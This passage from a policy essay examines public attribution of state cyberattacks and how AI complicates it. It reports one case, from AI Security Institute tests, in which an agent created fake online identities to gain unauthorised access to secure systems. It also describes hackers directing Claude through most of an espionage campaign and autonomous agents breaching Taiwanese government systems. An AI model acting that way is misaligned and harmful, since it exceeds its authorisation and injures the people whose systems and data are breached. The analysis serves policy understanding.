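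Her main evidence is that Chinese hacking of American targets fell steeply after the United States charged five Chinese officers in May 2014. North Korea's Lazarus Group, which steals money for the regime, carried on after its indictment. Two Iranians accused of running the SamSam ransomware, who she thinks were mainly seeking a thrill, stopped at once. Sandworm continued, and in April 2022 the State Department was offering up to $10 million for information on its indicted members.

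The theory fits these cases, but Nguyen had to infer the motives from the hackers' behaviour, which makes it possible to choose whichever motive fits the outcome. She classes Sandworm as partly profit-seeking, for example, because such operations collect data indiscriminately. The Chinese decline also has another possible explanation. In September 2015, while Washington was threatening sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. Nguyen rejects such explanations and concludes that the indictment caused the decline because the two coincided. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out other causes by itself.

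She is also sceptical of joint statements. She thinks the July 2021 coalition failed because it accused China of breaking its promises, which a country can do and still be a respected power, and because it drew attention away from the criminal charges announced that day. Her evidence for the failure is mostly the angry reaction in Chinese state media, which is a poor guide to what Chinese hackers did next.

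Two of Nguyen's other findings concern what governments should add to an accusation. When the United States charged and sanctioned the Mabna Institute, an Iranian hacking contractor, on the same day, the contractor's attacks increased. She suggests that sanctions work better as a threat, because people already under sanctions have less to lose. This contradicts Hanson's advice, though it rests on one case. She also finds that arrests are less rare than the word "bare" implies. Of 15 American indictments of Russian hackers who did not work for the state, 12 led to convictions, often after the accused travelled abroad. Officers who stay in Russia face much less risk.

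Most other assessments are more pessimistic. Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire (2025), in *Calling Out Russia*, report that academic research suggests public attribution has failed to deter attackers, and call for more empirical work. At a workshop described in the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026), panellists including a British official and a former Estonian cyber ambassador thought the effect on behaviour was unclear and might be waning. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, the states that Washington has accused most often, as still the leading threats.

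This evidence doesn't settle whether naming states has changed what they do, because it has gaps that more cases will not fill. A state that decides against an attack leaves no trace of the decision, and undetected intrusions are missing too. As Just Security points out, much of what the public knows about state hacking comes from attributions. A rising count may therefore mean more attacks or only a greater willingness to accuse.

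Governments also choose which operations to name. *Strategic Publicity?*, a Stanford thesis on American attributions from 2010 to 2020, found that they came through four separate channels, without a unified policy process. It also found that neither relations with the accused state nor American domestic politics systematically affected their timing, so politics is a little less likely to distort before-and-after comparisons. The findings also mean that an attacker would struggle to find a consistent policy in who gets named and when.

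The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group, since no one can observe what Russia would have done if it had not been blamed for NotPetya. Among the victims, the closest comparison is between France, which avoided naming states for years, and the United Kingdom, which named them often. Russia attacked both, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, and accusations by allies would have affected Russia's calculation in both cases.

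### Shaming without a settled norm

Accused states deny the charge or decline to comment, and carry on. Finnemore and Hollis (2020), in *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, argue that the results have been poor because shaming presupposes a norm that everyone already accepts. A government accused of torture disputes the facts or says that what it did was something else, rather than defending torture. In cyberspace the rules are less clear and less widely shared, so there is often no firm rule that a state can be shamed for breaking.

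They propose that accusations can instead help create the norm. An accusation is an "opening bid" in which the accuser describes some conduct, condemns it and implies that nobody should do it. Other states can accept all or part of the bid, or reject it. If enough of them accept similar bids for long enough, a norm may form, and eventually a rule of customary law. Eichensehr, who reviewed the article for the legal journal Jotwell, found this the most interesting of the functions the article describes.

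NotPetya fits the theory only in part. States had agreed in 2015 not to damage critical infrastructure intentionally, so a norm existed, at least on paper, but the accusers chose not to cite it. Russia's response also resembles the behaviour that Finnemore and Hollis associate with settled norms. Russia denied responsibility and did not argue that states may release such malware. This could be a sign that the norm has some influence, but denial is easy, so it could equally be habit.

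The accusers may have said nothing about law because states fear having the same legal language turned on their own operations. Berkil, in *Accusations and International Law in Global Cybersecurity*, reports that an earlier draft of the article suggested this. By October 2018 the British were willing to accuse the GRU of a "flagrant violation of international law", but they still did not say which law.

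Another argument in the draft was that an accusation carries more weight the more the accused values its relationship with the accuser. If so, the NotPetya coalition's accusation would carry limited weight with Russia, whose relations with most of its accusers were already poor in 2018 and have since become far worse.

### Other uses of naming, and who takes part

Officials who defend naming usually cite benefits that do not require the attacker to feel shame, such as warning defenders and preparing the ground for sanctions. In April 2018, for example, British and American agencies accused Russia of breaking into routers and published a technical alert with the accusation. According to OODA Loop, Five Eyes officials argued at a conference in Scotland that naming helps create norms and build coalitions against attackers. These benefits are easier to observe than deterrence. But a coalition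 is useful mainly for what it does next, and judging by the July 2021 statements, its members may have agreed on little.

France joined the accusers late. For years it published technical descriptions of attacks without naming the state behind them. Its officials worried that an accusation would close off dialogue, and they thought private warnings worked better. They also had less intelligence to draw on than the Five Eyes. In spring 2025 France attributed the hacking group APT28 to the GRU, its first public attribution of cyber operations to Russia. On 13 May President Macron announced that France would now systematically attribute hostile Russian acts. The acts it confirmed included the hacking of his own 2017 election campaign, which the United States had blamed on the GRU in 2020.

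Jalabert and colleagues think France changed its policy because relations with Moscow were already so bad that an accusation would do little further harm, and because Macron wanted the French public to take the Russian threat more seriously. They do not attribute the change to new evidence that naming works. The policy covers only Russia, and France has treated China more gently. If the draft by Finnemore and Hollis is right about relationships, governments in general find it easiest to accuse states with which they already have bad relations, and those states have the least reason to care about being accused.

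Many governments in the Global South still do not join public attributions of cyberattacks. RUSI's *Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South*, based on workshops held in December 2025, gives several reasons. Western governments often share too little information for others to judge an accusation, and they appear to apply double standards. A mistaken accusation could bring humiliation or retaliation, and many countries have more urgent problems than hacking. Participants also doubted that naming states stops attacks unless sanctions or indictments follow, and these countries do not yet routinely use either.

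Some states name attackers, but often without naming the government suspected of backing them. In 2025 Singapore publicly identified UNC3886, a hacking group that security companies link to China, but did not name China. India and Pakistan have likewise named groups without explicitly blaming each other's governments. China, once reluctant to make accusations, now accuses the United States and Taiwan increasingly often. These omissions and counter-accusations matter more to the theory that accusations build norms than another Western government joining a joint attribution. If only American allies invoke a rule, and only against their rivals, other states will see it as a way to attack those rivals.

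## Naming states that misuse AI

Technology companies, rather than governments, have made most of the public accusations that states use AI for hacking. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, gives several examples. In one, Google reported that APT28, the group France links to the GRU, had used a language model in a data-theft tool against Ukrainian targets. A company's accusation does not count as public attribution until a government adopts it. Governments do not appear to have done so in two prominent cases, one in 2025 and one in 2026.

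### The Claude campaign of 2025

In September 2025 hackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published two months later, blames a Chinese state-sponsored group.

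Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, a human operator spent two to ten minutes on a sequence that took Claude one to four hours. The hackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported stolen login details that did not work.

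Anthropic gave far more detail about what the hackers did than about who they were. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that the company had "high confidence" in its accusation but did not explain how it had identified the group or name the targets. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. American and allied agencies had recently published such indicators in a warning about Chinese espionage.

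China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence". Russia had made the same complaint in 2018, and in both cases outsiders had no way to check the accusation.

No government appears to have joined Anthropic's attribution. In December 2025 two US senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote to the White House's national cyber director to call for a "robust response", but a letter from two legislators is not a government finding. They credited the attribution to Anthropic throughout, and asked when the company had alerted officials, which agencies were investigating and whether the hackers had targeted the US government. Anthropic had notified the authorities, so officials may have examined its evidence privately. Their public silence could mean that they doubted the evidence, wanted to protect an investigation,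 or saw little point in denouncing another case of spying.

### The Taiwan intrusion of 2026

In early July 2026, AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) summarises research on the attack by Dream, an Israeli security firm. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents also moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

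Dream could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. Taipei Times (2026) reports that Dream's researchers suspected a link to China because the attackers' internal communications were in simplified Chinese. Mainland China uses simplified characters and Taiwan does not. The script is a reasonable clue about where the operators came from, but a weak one about whether they worked for a government, and an attacker could plant it. Dream did not blame a specific actor or group (OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*).

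Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attacks on 13 August, a day after Dream published its research. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that the ministry blamed "overseas hackers" and said it had determined the source, but did not disclose it. The ministry's statement did not mention China. The ministry also described a mixture of manual work and attacks by agents, WDEZ reports, which suggests more human involvement than press coverage of a "fully autonomous" attack did.

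The government said it knew where the attack came from but chose not to tell the public, and gave no reason. Lee, who was in Taiwan that July, found that people there talked without much alarm about more than two million intrusion attempts a day, so one more may not have seemed to merit a separate accusation.

### Warnings without an accusation

In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), six leaders of Five Eyes cyber security agencies warn that advanced AI will transform cyberattacks within months and that adversaries already use it to move faster. They urge organisations to install security updates sooner, replace outdated systems and prepare for breaches. Their joint statement doesn't name any state or attack. Such a warning is much easier to agree on than an accusation, because nobody has to share secret evidence or settle who was responsible.

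The annual review that Britain's NCSC published on 3 November 2026 comes closer, but it names China in a forecast rather than for something it has done. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes British press reports of the review. The NCSC expects that AI will probably enable a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, and that countries including China will start using AI routinely in cyberattacks. Britain does accuse Chinese organisations of specific attacks, as in December 2025, when it sanctioned two China-based companies over cyberattacks on the UK and its allies.

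In the newspaper's reply, Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy, said that Western countries were the ones turning AI into a weapon. He also said that Britain wanted to keep its own ability to attack while denying others a deterrent.

No joint attribution appears to have accused a state of using AI in an attack, though the allies still make joint accusations about conventional techniques. In April 2026, the NSA, Britain's NCSC, Australia's cyber agency and others issued a joint advisory on hackers linked to China who hide behind networks of hijacked devices (NSA (2026)).

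The nearest equivalent for AI is an advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued on 8 September 2026. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting the capabilities of American AI models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

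This falls short of a joint attribution of AI misuse because all three agencies belong to one country, they accused companies rather than a state, and the companies were allegedly copying AI, not attacking anyone with it. Awareness is also a weak form of state involvement, near the point on Healey's scale where a government ignores hackers on its territory. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said that American companies also practise distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). Months earlier, Uren (2026) had doubted that American plans to counter distillation would worry China's AI companies (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

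### What the proposals would add

Five proposals for dealing with AI-enabled hacking would each help with some part of an accusation. None centres on naming states or recommends copying the NotPetya response, so the comparison with NotPetya is only an analogy.

Two papers are mainly about evidence. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities, and recommends that AI developers and policymakers build one. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) proposes an international network, INTAiC, in which AI companies, security firms, researchers and public agencies would pool what they know. The network would publish a yearly index of how attackers misuse AI and brief the UN, the G7 and other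 bodies on the results.

INTAiC would give governments a shared picture of the threat, but little of the evidence they need to accuse a particular state of a particular attack. Partners would contribute what they already publish or choose to share, and the Forum sees more value in showing trends than in establishing whether AI played a part in any single attack.

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, offers questions to help officials choose among diplomatic, law enforcement, financial, trade, military and intelligence responses. These questions would help governments decide on penalties before making an accusation, a step Hanson found missing in 2018. RAND also recommends rehearsing scenarios, which would let governments learn in advance what evidence they would want.

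Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) urges "middle powers", countries that cannot match the United States or China in AI, to coordinate. They could share information about threats, set up cross-border response teams and keep private channels open for a crisis, perhaps through Switzerland, Singapore or the UK. The paper cites the 2017 attacks to show the need for technical expertise, trusted information and private channels, but does not mention the joint accusations that followed. It also attributes NotPetya to a "Russia-backed cybercriminal group", although Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military.

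Csernatoni and Pawlak make the most detailed recommendations. They want the EU to require organisations that deploy AI agents to monitor them, record their actions, limit what they may do and report serious failures. High-risk deployments would need at least political approval and a written risk assessment. They also want the EU to press for international red lines against autonomous cyber operations that target hospitals, civilian critical infrastructure or systems such as nuclear command. The records would help investigators, and an accuser could use the red lines to decide which conduct to condemn. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that red lines will work only if backed by credible deterrence, which they doubt Europe has the capabilities to provide.

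### How AI changes the five steps

The table compares NotPetya with the two AI cases at each step from detection to cost.

| Step | NotPetya, 2017 | Claude campaign, 2025 | Taiwan intrusion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Victims in about 60 countries lost data | Anthropic saw the activity on its own service | Taiwanese monitors and Dream both found it |
| Identify | Governments blamed Russia | Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group | The ministry says it knows the source |
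| Agree among allies | Several governments made or endorsed the accusation | No government is known to have joined | No joint statement is known |
| Publish | Accusation without technical evidence | Account of the operation without technical indicators | Dream's research, but no official culprit |
| Impose a cost | Sanctions and criminal charges | Anthropic banned the accounts | No known penalty |

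**Detection.** Espionage can go unnoticed for years, but Anthropic mapped the 2025 campaign within ten days of noticing it because it held the provider records, the logs of accounts, prompts and outputs that a company keeps when it runs an AI model. CNAS argues that Anthropic caught the campaign only because the hackers used its platform. If they had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, there would have been no such records. The Paris Peace Forum reports that attackers are moving to these models.

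Firms that monitor networks and computers can still detect a break-in, but they usually cannot tell whether an AI model was involved. A government can accuse a state of breaking into a ministry without proving that it used AI, and needs that proof only if its complaint is about the AI.

**Identification.** Provider records may show what an operator asked for, in which language and at what hours, which a victim would not normally see. But the account may belong to someone else. Otto describes an activist who used stolen access keys to attack European political parties, and the Paris Peace Forum describes resellers who buy access through fraudulent accounts and sell it anonymously.

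AI also weakens some older clues. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated operation as a sign of state backing. Anthropic no longer considers this reliable, because criminal groups, a suspected state spy and the activist all ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The hackers in the 2025 campaign relied mostly on freely available security tools, which leave investigators less to match with past attacks than custom malware does. An operator's behaviour can still be a useful clue, though. Anthropic linked the Russian-aligned campaign in its 2026 report to Russian state espionage because the operator's behaviour matched that of a known group, Midnight Blizzard.

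AI agents make it harder to establish who decided what. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that an agent might pick targets or escalate an attack beyond its instructions. They argue that the state that deployed it remains legally responsible, but that the evidence is harder to assemble. In the Claude campaign, people still approved the important steps, and records of those approvals would be good evidence of intent. An agent may also try to break into systems without orders from any state. Guo and Li cite an August 2026 disclosure by Britain's AI Security Institute that, during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, an agent had created fake online identities to gain unauthorised access to secure systems.

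The governments that attributed NotPetya in 2018 shared intelligence they had collected themselves. When a state misuses a commercial AI model, the company that provides the model holds much of the evidence and may decide which governments see it first. The largest such companies are American, so European allies would often depend on an American firm, the US government or both for evidence. Several governments could then endorse one company's finding without adding evidence of their own, which was already a weakness of the NotPetya coalition.

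The AI company supplying evidence may also have disputes with the accusing government. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of Claude. Such a dispute need not stop the two from sharing evidence about hackers, but it would give the accused state an easy way to question the accusation.

Like the 2018 statements, Anthropic's 2025 report would fail Eichensehr's test because outsiders could not verify the link to the state. Publishing a provider's records could expose victims, innocent users and the company's detection methods. But a company can sometimes reveal more. In its 2026 report, Anthropic said that more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts were behind what it called the largest distillation campaign it had measured, though readers have to trust its count.

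An AI company can impose a small penalty by closing accounts, without waiting for any government. But the attacker can open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can take back. Csernatoni and Pawlak suggest targeting other services that attackers need, such as cloud computing, hosting and payments. Governments can already do this with conventional infrastructure. Lee recounts that in August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind a scanning platform and a relay network that a Chinese contractor group had used for years.

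AI can also make exposure less of a deterrent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack is worth 100 to a state and takes 30 in resources. If victims name the attacker half the time, the harm from exposure has to exceed 140 to deter the state. If AI cuts the resources to 10, that threshold rises to 180. If open-weight models also halve the chance of exposure, it rises to 360. Some evidence suggests that AI is reducing the resources that attacks take. Lee reports that the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they handed some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models.

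### Would an accuser have a norm to cite?

One objection is that states have not agreed what counts as misusing AI, so an accuser has no rule to cite. The Paris Peace Forum warns of a "normative vacuum", because AI's abilities change within weeks while international negotiations take years. There is also no agreed standard for recording that a cyber incident involved AI.

This objection is weak for destructive attacks. The UN norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure applies whatever tool a state uses. If Russia released an AI-written worm like NotPetya, the accusers could cite the norm they failed to cite in 2018.

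The objection is stronger for the two cases above, which were mainly espionage. The Taiwan intruders reached energy companies and a nuclear safety agency, but there are no reports that they disrupted anything. To condemn the intrusion, an accuser would have to explain why it was worse than ordinary spying. It might say that no state should release AI agents into systems where a mistake could endanger the public. Under Finnemore and Hollis's theory, that would be an initial proposal for a new norm, and the red lines that Csernatoni and Pawlak suggest could supply its wording.

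### The accusers use AI too

Another objection is that the states most likely to make accusations also use AI in cyber operations. Guo and Li cite a *Financial Times* report from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help it deploy Mythos, one of the company's most capable models, for offensive operations. The report left open whether the engineers were assisting active operations. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an American cyber strategy from March 2026 that promotes AI tools and treats offensive operations as a more routine part of foreign policy.

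In October 2025, China accused the NSA of attacking its national time centre with 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons". It said it had evidence but did not publish it (Fortune, 2025). A Western accusation about AI would probably prompt a similar one in return, and governments that already suspect double standards would have little reason to favour one accusation over the other.

One reply is that a state can use AI for spying and still object when another state uses it to shut down a hospital. This reply works if the accuser condemns the target or the damage rather than the use of AI, and avoids doing the same thing itself. Anthropic's reported work for the NSA creates a further problem when the company supplies the evidence, because China can describe it as a contractor for China's opponent. Evidence that a third party could examine would answer that charge better than having more allied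 governments back the accusation.
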